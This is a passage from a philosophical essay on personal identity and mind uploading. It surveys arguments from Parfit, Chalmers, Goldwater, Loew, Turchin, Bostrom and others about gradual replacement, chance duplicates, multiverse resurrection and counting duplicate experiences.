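The fourth step is probably the weakest. Someone could agree that fission is better than an ordinary death, because two women will carry on her projects and love her children, but still think she has lost something. Psychological links might matter to people mainly because, in ordinary life, they come with being the same person. This would explain why the dying traveller isn't consoled when his replica promises to finish his book. Parfit answers that the traveller should be consoled, and that his fear comes from believing in the further fact.

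Chalmers considers fission the optimist's best reply to the argument about BioDave and DigiDave. On this view, Dave survives as both, even though he isn't identical to either, and survival is what he should care about. But this leaves a legal problem, since both would seem to have the same right to Dave's house, job and marriage.

Michael Cerullo's theory of *branching identity* goes further than Parfit's. On Cerullo's theory, consciousness continues wherever a person's psychological structure continues, and identity can continue along more than one branch. After a nondestructive upload, Dave's own consciousness would continue in both the brain and the computer, which makes uploading more attractive than it is on Parfit's view. But Cerullo, unlike Parfit, has to explain how one person can become two without the two being identical to each other. If he says simply that Dave is identical to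 both, he gives up the ordinary logic of identity.

David Lewis kept the ordinary logic of identity by holding that two people shared Dave's body before the upload, much as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they divide. Mark Walker rejects this in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* and instead distinguishes types from tokens. The word "banana", for example, contains three tokens of one type, the letter *a*. Walker had argued earlier, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, that uploading destroys the token person but preserves the type, and that this loss may be acceptable. Most of his critics could agree with that description but would still disagree about whether the loss is acceptable, because BioDave is a token and may not be comforted that his type will go on.

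### The argument from gradual uploading

In his optimistic argument, Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. Dave₁ is the person after one month and Dave₁₀₀ is the person after 100 months, when no original brain tissue remains. He assumes that the replacement preserves consciousness.

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's Dave.
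2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic Williams used, since if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. The first is hard to deny because 1% is so little. Anyone who denies it faces the same argument with single neurons, and would have to say that losing one neuron could kill a person. Neurons die all the time, so people might then be dying without noticing.

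One reply is that small changes can add up. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but this doesn't prove that a single grain is a heap. Dave's survival could likewise come in degrees, so that each month's Dave survives almost completely into the next month but only slightly into the final one. Chalmers objects that the body also replaces its matter over the years, and nobody thinks this gradually kills us. He adds that Dave could stay awake throughout. If replacing a few neurons never interrupts his consciousness, he has a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end, which Chalmers considers very strong evidence that one person has lived through it.

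He then speeds up the process. If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit, the machine replaces the whole brain at once:

1. Dave survives as Dave₁₀₀ in gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he survives as DigiDave in instant uploading.
3. So Dave survives instant uploading.

Chalmers thinks a pessimist should reject the second premise, because a person's continuing from one system to the next may depend on the intermediate stages. A ship stays the same ship if its planks are replaced one at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. But he doubts how far we can rely on this comparison, because the question about the ship seems partly a matter of words and the question about Dave does not.

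The two arguments contradict each other, so at least one of their premises is false. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and he would choose it if he could.

### Whether gradual replacement is safer

Wiley and Koene (2016) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that it is irrational to prefer gradual replacement to scan-and-copy, which freezes and scans the brain, then builds an artificial brain from the scan. To make the comparison fair, they assume that both procedures produce the same object, down to the last atom. They link the two through a third procedure, which replaces every neuron in place at the same instant.

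Wiley and Koene first argue that the distance a mind's functions move doesn't determine whether the person survives. Scan-and-copy moves the functions across a room, but instant replacement moves them too, because an artificial neuron can't occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces. Each function jumps about 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres, and across 86 billion neurons these jumps add up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. If distance mattered, there would have to be either an exact distance at which a person suddenly died or a range in which the result was, say, 30% the old person and 70% somebody new, and Wiley and Koene find both absurd.

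They then make the same argument about speed. Even "gradual" replacement would be fast, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons per second, and finishing in one day would mean replacing about a million per second. They see no reason why a slightly faster rate should turn survival into death when the final brain is the same, and no way for anyone to detect the difference.

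Wiley and Koene put too much weight on the results being identical. A painting and a perfect forgery can match atom for atom, but only one is the original, because originality depends on history. It matters whether someone restored the old canvas or painted a new one, but not how fast they worked.

Weber replies that we already think the rate of replacement matters for ordinary objects. A car that gets a new part every month stays the same car, but if mechanics threw away every part on Monday and assembled new ones on Tuesday, the owner would have a new car. He thinks this is because new parts need time to become part of the working whole. He imagines an object with 100 parts, in which a new part counts as an old one after three steps. If one part is replaced per step, only three parts are new at any time, so 97% of the parts keeping the object going are old. That share falls to 70% if ten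 parts are replaced per step, and to zero if all are replaced at once.

Weber therefore has to accept either a sharp boundary or a range of borderline cases somewhere between slow and instant replacement. He does, and points out that we have to accept this for cars and trees anyway. His argument shows that someone can reasonably prefer gradual replacement. It won't persuade people who hold the wide psychological view, because they don't think survival requires keeping the same hardware.

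### Could only an abstract mind be uploaded?

*Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater, 2021) compares uploading a mind to sending a fax. The original sheet of paper stays in the fax machine, which sends instructions for marking another sheet. Uploading a file works the same way, so Goldwater argues that a mind can be uploaded only if it is the kind of thing that can exist in two places at once, as information can.

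Goldwater argues that a person could survive uploading only if people are like novels rather than paintings. If someone scans a novel and burns every printed copy, the novel survives, because it is an *abstract object*, something that many physical copies can share. A painting is one particular physical thing, so if someone scans it and burns the canvas, only a picture of it survives. If people were like novels, every copy would equally be the person, and it wouldn't matter which came first. The main theories of identity, including Locke's, treat people as particular things, so Goldwater thinks none of them can allow that a person could survive uploading.

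This would also block Chalmers's optimistic argument. Goldwater says that gradual uploading isn't uploading, because it replaces parts inside one body and sends nothing out of it. Goldwater compares it to replacing a sheet of paper fibre by fibre, which doesn't send a fax however quickly it is done. Weber thinks this is only a dispute about words, but it is more than that when DigiDave wakes up on a distant server, because replacing parts inside a skull, however quickly, would never put a mind there. But if radio links move each neuron's work to an outside computer, the mind does end up elsewhere, with every intermediate stage in place, and Goldwater's comparison doesn't fit.

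Olson doubts that a person could be an abstract pattern, because people change, as when they fall asleep or wake up, and patterns don't. Moving chairs from a square into a circle gives them a new pattern but doesn't make the square pattern round. A body also has countless patterns, including the position of its limbs and the flow of food through its gut, and Olson can't see what would make exactly one of them conscious.

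Goldwater, who doesn't claim that people are abstract, answers that authors revise novels, so some abstract objects can change. But if two publishers revise the same novel differently, they soon have two texts. Similarly, BioDave and DigiDave would start to differ within a second, and the idea that they share one abstract mind would fit them less well every day. If they did share a mind, killing BioDave would be no worse than destroying one copy of a book, as long as DigiDave was up to date.

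### A person rebuilt from records long after death

Williams's example of Guy Fawkes is closer to reconstruction from records than to uploading, because Fawkes's brain no longer existed. The table applies each theory to conscious, accurate copies.

| Theory | Destructive scan | Scan that spares the original | Copy from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, wide | Same person | Disputed, because two people qualify | Same person, if records are a good enough link |
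| Psychological, narrow | Different person | Different person | Different person |
| Biological | Different person | Different person | Different person |
| Closest continuer | Same person, if close enough | Different person | Same person, if close enough and without a better rival |
| Further fact | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Abstract mind | Same person | Same person | Same person, if the pattern matches |

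Most theories treat reconstruction much as they treat uploading. Someone who thinks that DigiDave is Dave after a destructive scan will probably also think that a perfectly rebuilt Einstein is Einstein. The wide psychological view raises the further question of what kind of causal link a continuing mind needs and whether a collection of letters can supply it.

Olson describes a case that makes the wide view look strange. Two societies have a detailed scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death in 1951. The British society wants answers to decades of accumulated questions but thinks he has suffered enough, so it plans to make only a replica. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself, to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing. If this produces Wittgenstein, there is no way to make a mere replica of him, and Olson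 takes it as obvious that originals and replicas differ.

A defender of the wide view can answer that the British society is mistaken about what it is doing. If a person continues wherever the right psychology continues, then the being the society proposes to question is Wittgenstein, and the society should cancel the plan. Parfit would add that it doesn't matter whether we call the being Wittgenstein, since it would suffer either way and would have the same relation to the man who died. Olson's case is a good test of whether someone really accepts the wide view, but it doesn't refute the view.

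The closest-continuer theory has difficulty with rivals that appear later. Suppose an AI built an accurate, conscious copy of Igor Kiriluk from his messages, and fifty years later someone revived his preserved brain. The revived man would continue Kiriluk more closely than the copy does. The theory would then have to say either that the copy stopped being Kiriluk after fifty years or that it never was Kiriluk, which nobody could have known before the revival.

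Real reconstructions would also be inaccurate, and what that means for identity depends on the theory. On the view that minds are abstract, an inaccurate copy of Clara is like a lost play that a scholar has rebuilt from quotations and reviews. It may be a good play, but the scenes the scholar invented aren't part of the original. Relation R accounts for inaccuracy better because connectedness comes in degrees. A copy that shares most of Clara's real memories and intentions is strongly connected to her, but a false memory of nearly drowning doesn't add to that connection, because it didn't come from anything that happened to her.

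Karpus and Strasser develop this idea for digital replicas, suggesting that a replica with all of someone's psychology would extend that person almost completely, while a poorer one would extend only "slivers" of their personhood. One of their examples of a poorer replica is a chatbot that Strasser and several colleagues made by training GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even experts found it difficult to tell the chatbot's answers from Dennett's, and people who weren't philosophers did no better than chance. Dennett had agreed to the project on condition that the chatbot would not outlive him, and the team deleted it after he died.

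Karpus and Strasser leave open whether something without consciousness can carry any of a person's psychology. If it can, the Dennett chatbot carried a sliver of Dennett. Even if it can't, the chatbot could pass slivers on by getting living people to adopt his beliefs. They accept that a book can do this too, so parts of Parfit may live on in his readers. They ask whether this is "bonkers" and offer two responses. One is to require that something be conscious, or able to form its own beliefs, to count as an extension of a person. The other is to accept the conclusion and add that a sliver of a person isn't a person.

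The second answer is consistent but offers little to anyone who wants to live again. Clara would most miss her memories of being somewhere and feeling something, and these connections are the hardest to recover. A being with her views on gardening would have some connection to her, but Clara would not call that surviving, since her sister has some connection to her too.

### What philosophers and other people think

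The PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers included these questions. The 2009 survey covered 931 philosophers, and 1,785 completed the 2020 survey, 23% of those invited. The 2020 group was broader, so the second row of the table gives the fairest comparison with 2009.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, similar departments | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
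| Teletransporter, 2020, all respondents | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Replacing the brain with a digital emulation, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

In the full 2020 group, 44% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 19% a biological view and 15% a further-fact view, with some choosing more than one. People's answers about the teletransporter varied with their theories. Chalmers reports that in 2009, 67% of those who favoured a psychological view chose survival and 22% chose death. Among those who favoured a biological view, 12% chose survival and 70% death. Among further-fact theorists, 33% chose survival and 47% death.

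The uploading question, on which a clear majority appears to reject survival, combines two issues: whether the emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. A philosopher who thinks that a digital emulation would feel nothing will answer "death" whatever their theory of identity. In the same survey, only 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. The teletransporter question avoids this problem because the replica has an ordinary living brain, and philosophers are much more evenly divided on it. Answers to the uploading and teletransporter questions were still strongly correlated (0.65). Biostasis practitioners are clearly unusual by comparison, since most leaned towards counting an ideal emulation as revival.

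People without philosophical training don't seem to apply the logic that Williams relied on. In experiments that Weaver and Turri published in 2018, participants consistently judged that the same person could exist in two places at once, which is close to what Cerullo says about branching. Hood and colleagues tested five- and six-year-olds with a machine that seemed to duplicate a live hamster. The children were more willing to say that the second hamster had the first one's physical features than its memories, so even at that age they didn't treat copying a body as copying a mind.

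Some researchers conclude that our everyday concept of identity breaks the rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes how such findings have instead led many philosophers to doubt that imaginary cases can teach us anything about identity, because inconsistent answers seem to come from bias. It also considers whether people might be responding to something real in the cases. For example, when participants say that one person is in two places, they may mean that both resulting people have what matters in survival, which Parfit could accept.

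Opinions could also change if uploading became common. Chalmers expects that people whose friends had gone through gradual uploading would soon find it "faintly ridiculous" to think that the process had killed them. Most philosophers would say that this reaction has no bearing on whether the friends had died. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) explores the idea that identity is socially constructed, which would give public acceptance a much larger role. Acceptance could certainly settle who keeps Dave's house and whether DigiDave may vote. It would reassure the traveller with the damaged heart much less, since he could know that everyone on Mars regarded his replica as him and still be afraid to die.

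## Copies with no causal link to the original

Suppose the radio signal in Parfit's story never reaches Mars. The machine there malfunctions and assembles atoms at random, and by extraordinary luck it produces a man exactly like the traveller, down to the shaving cut. He remembers pressing the button on Earth. Anyone who thinks a replica built from the signal is the traveller has to decide whether this man is too.

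If the universe lasts forever or contains enough parallel worlds, even very unlikely events, such as a copy of someone's mind arising by chance, may be certain to happen somewhere. Some people have also proposed bringing back the dead by generating minds at random.

### What has to cause the likeness

Parfit distinguished three views about how a later person must have got their memories and character if the earlier person is to survive:

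- On the *narrow* view, the memories and character must have their normal cause, so the same brain must carry them forward.
- On the *wide* view, any reliable cause is enough, such as a scanner that nearly always works.
- On the *widest* view, any cause is enough, however unreliable.

Weber's "wide" version is the same as Parfit's widest. Parfit thought that an unreliable cause doesn't diminish what matters in survival. He compared such a cause to a treatment that usually fails but occasionally cures someone completely. A patient choosing a treatment should prefer a more reliable one, but if the unreliable treatment works, the cure is just as good.

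The philosopher Scott Campbell goes further and requires no causal link at all. Loew, in *Boltzmannian Immortality*, quotes him as saying that an "incredible coincidence" could replace the causal link if it led to exactly the same result. On this view, called *psychological sequentialism*, the man the broken machine assembled would do just as well as the ordinary replica. One of the main arguments for it is that he would have all the traveller's traits and inclinations, and so everything the traveller cares about preserving.

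Brueckner and Buford (2013), in *Against Psychological Sequentialism*, criticise Campbell for giving up even Parfit's widest requirement. Yi (2018), in *Against Psychological Sequentialism*, argues that if Campbell were right, a man should be content to have his body destroyed, as long as chance then produced a series of short-lived beings whose mental states followed on from his. Yi finds this implausible and so rejects the view.

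Campbell could answer that the series would feel like an ordinary afternoon from the inside, and that many people find teletransporters just as horrifying. But a teletransporter also preserves the causal link between people's decisions and their later actions, which the series lacks. If one of the short-lived beings decides to make tea, a later being happens to be holding a kettle, but the decision didn't cause this. People care about carrying out their intentions, and nobody in the series can do that.

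Pruss (2007), in *argument against psychological identity*, raises a difficulty for anyone who requires reliability to exclude lucky copies. He separates a copy's *accuracy*, or how closely it matches the original, from the *reliability* of the process, or how likely it was to produce a copy that accurate. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced a man with Pruss's mental states, the man would be an accurate copy, but Pruss thinks he would clearly be someone else. Psychological theorists therefore seem to need reliability as well as accuracy.

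Pruss imagines an evil neurologist, Dr. Black, who is in the laboratory during a mind transfer. Black nearly always sabotages these transfers by sending a copy of his own mind instead, but this time he gets distracted and does nothing. His presence made the transfer very unreliable, so the subject apparently doesn't survive, even though Black didn't interfere. Pruss finds this absurd. He adds that Black could also follow someone around every day, always planning to tamper with their brain but never doing it, and would kill them merely by being there. Pruss concludes that psychological theories are false.

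A theorist could instead drop the demand for reliability and require only that the original explain the likeness. When Black does nothing, the copy remembers a shaving cut because the subject had one. If the subject had cut his other cheek, the copy would remember that instead. But nothing about Pruss explains what the man from the swamp remembers. This requirement excludes the lucky copy without making anyone's survival depend on a bystander.

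### Loew's argument that we will survive our deaths

Campbell thought that perfect coincidences would never occur in practice. Loew replies that they almost certainly will:

1. *Entropy*, roughly the disorder of a system, almost always increases, but this is only a matter of probability. A gas could by chance arrange itself into a piano.
2. If the universe lasts for ever, it will eventually reach equilibrium, a state of maximum entropy. Parts of it will still occasionally fluctuate into order.
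3. Given endless time, every possible fluctuation will almost certainly happen. One of them will be an exact duplicate of Clara as she was shortly before her death, with her brain working. Loew calls this a *Boltzmann duplicate*, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann.
4. On Campbell's view, Clara survives as the duplicate because the match is enough.
5. On the widest causal view, she also survives, because her mental states help to cause the duplicate's.

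The third step is that even an unlikely fluctuation becomes almost certain given enough time. If it has the same chance *p* of happening in each era, the chance that it still hasn't happened after *n* eras is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a million, this is 37% after a million eras and less than 0.005% after ten million. With a smaller *p*, it takes more eras to reach the same odds.

The fourth step works only under some definitions of sequentialism. As Yi describes the view, the two sets of mental states must be close in time, which would exclude a duplicate that appears billions of years later. But someone who thinks no causal link is necessary would struggle to explain why a long gap should matter, especially since Clara wouldn't notice it.

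More surprisingly, Clara could affect a duplicate who appears long after every visible trace of Clara has gone. Loew uses a common test, on which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose that Clara saw a white light just before she died, and that the duplicate remembers a white light. If Clara had not seen it, her brain would have been in a different physical state. Under deterministic laws, any difference in the world at one time means a difference at every later time. The duplicate can form only from an extraordinarily precise arrangement of particles, and almost any slight change to it would have left the particles disordered. Without Clara seeing the light, the duplicate would almost certainly never have formed or remembered anything, so by Loew's test, her seeing the light caused the memory.

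Loew also thinks Clara survives on the wide view, which requires a reliable cause. He imagines a transporter whose destination depends on tiny details. It sends a traveller to Mars today but would have sent her to Venus if the air pressure had been slightly higher. She can rely on arriving somewhere, and Loew thinks this is all the reliability she needs. Similarly, if Clara had grown up in China, this particular duplicate would not have formed, but her life would have helped cause a different duplicate with memories of China somewhere else.

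That leaves the narrow view, which requires the same brain. On that view, no method would let anyone survive the destruction of their brain, so Loew concludes that if surviving death is possible, we will almost certainly survive it.

### Does everything cause everything?

Loew's reasoning implies that the position of a cup on his desk also causes his duplicate's memories, because moving the cup would have changed the distant future too. He accepts this, and says that events have far more causes than anyone would mention in explaining them, and that the widest view requires only that a person's psychology be one of those causes.

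This answer is inadequate. If the white light caused Clara's duplicate to remember a white light, it also caused the duplicate to remember learning to read. It also caused chance duplicates of her sister and Napoleon, since they would form from equally delicate arrangements. Clara therefore has the same causal relation to all of them, and only the likeness makes one a better candidate for being her. In practice, Loew's version of the widest view is the same as Campbell's, so it gives no reason for satisfaction to people who wanted a causal link because they thought coincidence wasn't enough.

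Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, distinguishes between causal claims that would still hold in somewhat different circumstances and "sensitive" ones that would not. A stone that breaks a window would also have broken it on a colder day. Clara's effect on her duplicate is about as sensitive as an effect can be, because it depends on the position of every cup.

The odd transporter doesn't help Loew much, because it still contains a scanner. Wherever the traveller arrives, her replica has her memories because the machine read them from her brain. Without the scanner, the machine would only create random people around the solar system, one of whom happened to match her. Loew admits that endless time would produce duplicates with memories of China whatever Clara's childhood had been like. He replies that an unrelated coincidental duplicate wouldn't stop a transporter from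 working, which is true, but in the endless universe *every* duplicate is coincidental.

The physics is uncertain too. If some events are truly random, as they are on several interpretations of quantum mechanics, the duplicate might have had the same tiny chance of forming whether or not Clara saw the light. Loew thinks that a different present would still change the later probabilities, but he accepts that this complicates the argument. He also assumes that time is infinite and that a universe in equilibrium keeps fluctuating. He quotes the cosmologist Sean Carroll in support, but Carroll and two colleagues later argued that an empty universe could settle into a state with no real fluctuations.

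Cosmologists have a strong reason to hope that Carroll is right. Small fluctuations are more likely than large ones, so an endless universe would produce far more isolated brains, each lasting a moment, than people with real histories. Anyone with our experiences would then probably be such a brain, with false memories of having studied cosmology, and so would have no real evidence for the theory that led to this conclusion. For the same reason, nearly all of Clara's complete duplicates would appear without air or a planet and die almost immediately. Rare exceptions would wake up somewhere comfortable, but most of the afterlife that Loew describes would closely resemble Yi's series of short-lived beings.

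### Swampman and apparent memory

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning breaks his body down into its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical duplicate. The duplicate, which Davidson called Swampman, walks to his house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson said that Swampman couldn't recognise them, because it had never met them, and he doubted that its words meant anything.

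Remembering an event normally requires more than having an accurate impression of it. In an example of Parfit's, a climber hears his companion shout something just before he falls and knocks himself out. The companion later tells him what the shout was, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. But a blow like that erases the memory of the last few moments, so his impression must come from what his companion told him. It is an *apparent memory* that happens to be accurate. Swampman's impressions of Davidson's life have even less connection with that life, and match it only by coincidence.

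If experience supervenes on the physical, Swampman would still have the same kind of experiences that Davidson would have had, including the feeling of remembering. A chance duplicate of Clara could likewise miss summers by the sea that the duplicate never had. If the duplicate lived long enough, she would form real memories, but only of events after she appeared.

If psychological continuity requires real memories, a chance duplicate doesn't have it. Loew considers a related objection, that a memory of Paris is about Paris only if it has the right causal connection to the city. He answers that some mental content may depend only on what is inside a person's head, and he thinks a duplicate could inherit the rest from the original. In his example, an Egyptian slave carves "Ramses oppressor" on a vase, and someone who finds it thousands of years later forms a belief about the same Ramses, although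 the connection is long and improbable.

But the vase carries the slave's message. If he had carved another ruler's name, the finder would have read that name instead. A closer comparison would be a rock that the wind, over thousands of years, had happened to scratch with the word "Ramses". The slave's breath might have altered the weather enough to affect the scratches, but they would not be a message from him.

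### Making every possible mind

In 2006 Paul Almond suggested producing such coincidences deliberately. In his thought experiment, which Turchin quotes, a technician loses the file containing someone's brain scan and fills an empty file with 1s and 0s from a device that relies on random quantum events. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of such an event happens, each in its own branch of reality. The technician therefore recreates the lost file in some branch and produces every other possible file in the others.

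Almost all of these technicians get garbage. Even if a mind needed only the 5 gigabytes that Zheng and Meister's figures allow, the file would have 40 billion bits. The right file would have a measure of 1 in 2⁴⁰ ᵇⁱˡˡⁱᵒⁿ, a number with about 12 billion digits.

Turchin points out that slightly wrong files would be much more common than the right one. For a file of 40 billion bits, there are 40 billion others with one wrong bit and about 800 billion billion with two. One wrong bit may do no harm, but even more of the possible files have serious errors. Turchin therefore expects the generator to produce many damaged versions of each person, and expects that these versions would probably suffer.

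Tipler's plan would simulate every possible human in one universe. Turchin and Chernyakov give his upper limit as 10 to the power of 10⁷⁰ possible people, far more than a computer the size of the visible universe could simulate. Tipler's plan also needs the universe to collapse, whereas Loew needs it to last for ever.

Running every possible person would also mean that a copy had no causal link to the original. A library of every possible book contains *Hamlet*, but it would do so even if Shakespeare had never lived. A reader could find the play there only by already knowing the text, because the library also contains versions with different endings. Similarly, Tipler's computer would contain Einstein whether or not he had been born, and picking him out would take as much information as describing him from scratch. The plan would therefore be useless to someone who misses a particular person.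 It might still give the dead person what they wanted, but only if having a matching copy is enough for survival.

### Smith or Simpson

Turchin wants to keep whatever the records show and leave the rest to chance. In his example, a man called Bob wants to bring back his dead friend John Smith but remembers only "John S". For simplicity, Turchin assumes that nothing about John matters except his name.

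| How Bob generates the name | Share of branches in which he gets John Smith |
|---|---|
| Random characters | Less than 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Random human names | About 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| A quantum coin toss between Smith and Simpson, the two names that fit | 1 in 2 |

Even the coin toss halves John Smith's measure, and the loss would be far greater for a real person. If an AI knew 99% of a 5-gigabyte mind, it would have to choose the other 400 million bits at random, and the right person would appear in only 1 in 2^(400 million) branches.

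Turchin thinks other worlds make up for the loss. Suppose another world is exactly like Bob's except that the dead friend's name was John Simpson. The Bob there also remembers only "John S", and he also tosses a quantum coin because he is in the same state of mind.

| World | Friend who died | Smith's measure after the toss | Simpson's measure after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's | John Smith | 0.5 | 0.5 |
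| The other Bob's | John Simpson | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both together | One of each | 1 | 1 |

Neither man's total measure has fallen. The Bobs can't communicate, but each can work out that the other will probably make the same choice. Turchin and Chernyakov call this an *acausal deal*. Perry (2021) makes a similar proposal and says that, across parallel worlds, all the restored information is authentic.

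The totals are equal only because Turchin's example has one Smith world for every Simpson world. Suppose there were nine Smith worlds and one Simpson world. Fair coins in all ten would reduce Smith's total measure from 9 to 5 and raise Simpson's from 1 to 5. To keep the original totals, Bob would need a coin that came up "Smith" 90% of the time. Perry considers using probability weights, but to set them for a whole mind, an AI would have to know how common each possible mind is among people who left the same records, so it would still have to infer minds from incomplete evidence.

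Another difficulty is that a mind's features depend on one another. A commenter on Turchin's earlier post, *resurrection of the dead via multiverse wide acausual*, pointed out that randomly chosen features would mostly produce people who could never have lived, with inconsistent memories and skills they had never practised. Turchin proposes randomising the life instead. An AI would choose the unknown surname at the start of a simulation and let John grow up with it, so that his signature and school nicknames would match it.

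Even with the right weights and consistent lives, the extra measure may not help John. Half of it is in Bob's world, where everything about the new Smith except the choice of surname comes from records that the real Smith left. The other half is in the world where Simpson died. An AI there built its Smith from Simpson's records, and our Smith contributed nothing to him. When another commenter said that identity might require causal continuity, Turchin replied that the records provide it. The records do connect the Smith in Bob's world to the original, but not the Smith in Simpson's world, who supplies the missing measure. The restoration therefore works only if matching the original is enough for identity, as Campbell thinks.

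It also isn't clear that losing measure is bad for anyone, since a man with a measure of 0.5 wouldn't feel any less alive. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes a dispute among supporters of the many-worlds interpretation about a person facing a device that will kill them unless a quantum event goes the right way. The physicist Max Tegmark and others think the person should always expect to survive, because they can only find themselves in a branch where they are alive. Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace think the person is in the same position as someone facing an ordinary risk of death in a single world.

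If Tegmark's side is right, John doesn't need his measure restored. He may not need Bob at all, since there would probably be branches where he recovered from whatever killed him. If Carroll's side is right, a tiny measure is like a tiny chance of survival, and Turchin has good reason to worry.

### How much the original explains

Suppose that only 100 yes-or-no facts about Clara matter. Her letters reveal 30 of them, another 30 are true of nearly everyone who grew up where she did, and the other 40 are equally likely to be true or false. Four methods each produce a copy that gets all 100 right:

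| Method | Facts that came from Clara | Facts that came from general knowledge | Facts matched by luck | Chance of a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate brain scan | 100 | 0 | 0 | Nearly certain |
| Reconstruction from her letters | 30 | 30 | 40 | 1 in 10¹² |
| Random human mind | 0 | 30 | 70 | 1 in 10²¹ |
| Random file or fluctuation | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ |

The copies are exactly alike, so nobody could tell them apart by talking to them. But they would not all be alike if Clara had been different. If she had learned to swim, the scanned copy would be able to swim. The reconstructed copy would change only if her letters had mentioned it, and the two random copies would not change.

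On Campbell's view, all four copies are equally good. If the likeness must be caused by the original, the scanned copy has a strong claim to continue Clara's life and the random copies have none. The reconstructed copy has a partial claim, based on the 30 facts in her letters. The 40 lucky guesses make it more like her but add no causal connection. They are still worth having, because false memories might distress the copy or mislead her family. But a memory produced by a coin toss isn't Clara's even if it is accurate, just as Swampman's memories aren't Davidson's.

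This gives people who want to be reconstructed another reason to keep a diary. If they wrote an entry about the sea, that part of the copy would come from them instead of from a lucky guess. Turchin also advises people to keep recording their lives, even though random generators might one day produce everyone, because the many-worlds interpretation could be false.

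## Several copies at once, and whether we could be copies

An AI that could make one copy of Clara could make a thousand, all running the same program and receiving the same signals. If the copies then have toothache, we can ask whether the AI has caused one toothache or a thousand. This question is separate from who the copies are, because one person could perhaps have two identical pains at once, and two people could perhaps share a single pain.

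### One toothache or a thousand?

In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) calls the two answers Duplication and Unification. According to Duplication, two brains in exactly the same state have two separate but matching experiences. According to Unification, they have one experience with two physical bases, much as a lamp connected to two batteries gives one light.

Bostrom defends Duplication by describing what would follow if Unification were true instead. Copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world. Torturing a man would add none either, if a brain somewhere else were already in the state that the torture would produce. If the universe is infinite, chance has almost certainly produced every possible brain state somewhere, so nothing anyone did could cause any pain or pleasure. Bostrom thinks we should reject Unification rather than accept this.

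He also argues that we couldn't trust our observations if each precise experience existed only once, however many brains had it. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will read it as 3.1 because of faulty instruments or hallucinations. We can trust our own reading because far more observers get the right figure than the wrong one. But if identical experiences counted only once, the wrong readings would be as common as the right ones, and ours would no longer be evidence of the actual temperature.

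Another of his arguments is weaker. He says that under Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that existed nowhere else, and stop at 10:34. A supporter of Unification could answer that the experience would continue after 10:34 and would only gain another physical basis.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff (1990) defends Unification by imagining two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A researcher swaps a quarter of one for the matching quarter of the other, and continues until the brains have traded all their matter. No single swap seems to move you across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. According to Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*, he thinks an experience is like a novel, which remains one novel however many copies exist. Bostrom replies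 that there could be two matching streams of experience throughout, one at each end of the table. The swaps make it hard to say which stream is yours, but they don't make it hard to say how many streams there are.

### Splitting a computer in two

If two computers can have two experiences, there must be some point at which the second one begins. Bostrom assumes that computers can be conscious and imagines one that runs a mind and its virtual surroundings. He then divides it, wire by wire:

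1. A signal passes along a copper wire.
2. Someone imagines a line down the middle of the wire, which no current happens to cross.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation along that line.
4. Someone moves the two halves apart.

Once every part has been split this way, there are two computers. Bostrom thinks the second experience begins when the insulation is added, because imagining a dividing line changes nothing and the insulated halves already work separately before anyone moves them apart. Without the insulation, if something had blocked the top half of a wire, the current would have flowed through the bottom half, whereas insulated halves respond only to their own inputs. The number of experiences therefore depends partly on what *would* have happened, even if the actual signals are the same.

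Some people take such cases as a reason not to count copies at all. *On building Omelas for shrimp* describes someone slicing lengthwise through a computer that runs on water. If each half supports a person, slicing has created somebody without adding any water or changing the computation. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* discusses the view that the number of physical copies is not well defined and so can't matter. But a count can be unclear in some cases and clear in others. Nobody can say exactly when one cloud becomes two, but a cloud over London and a cloud over Tokyo are certainly two clouds.

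Bostrom also considers what happens partway through, when an engineer doubles the circuits a few at a time. Doubling a single component duplicates no experience, because one component is too simple to support any. Once the doubled section is large enough, part of the experience, such as the toothache, might exist twice while the rest exists once.

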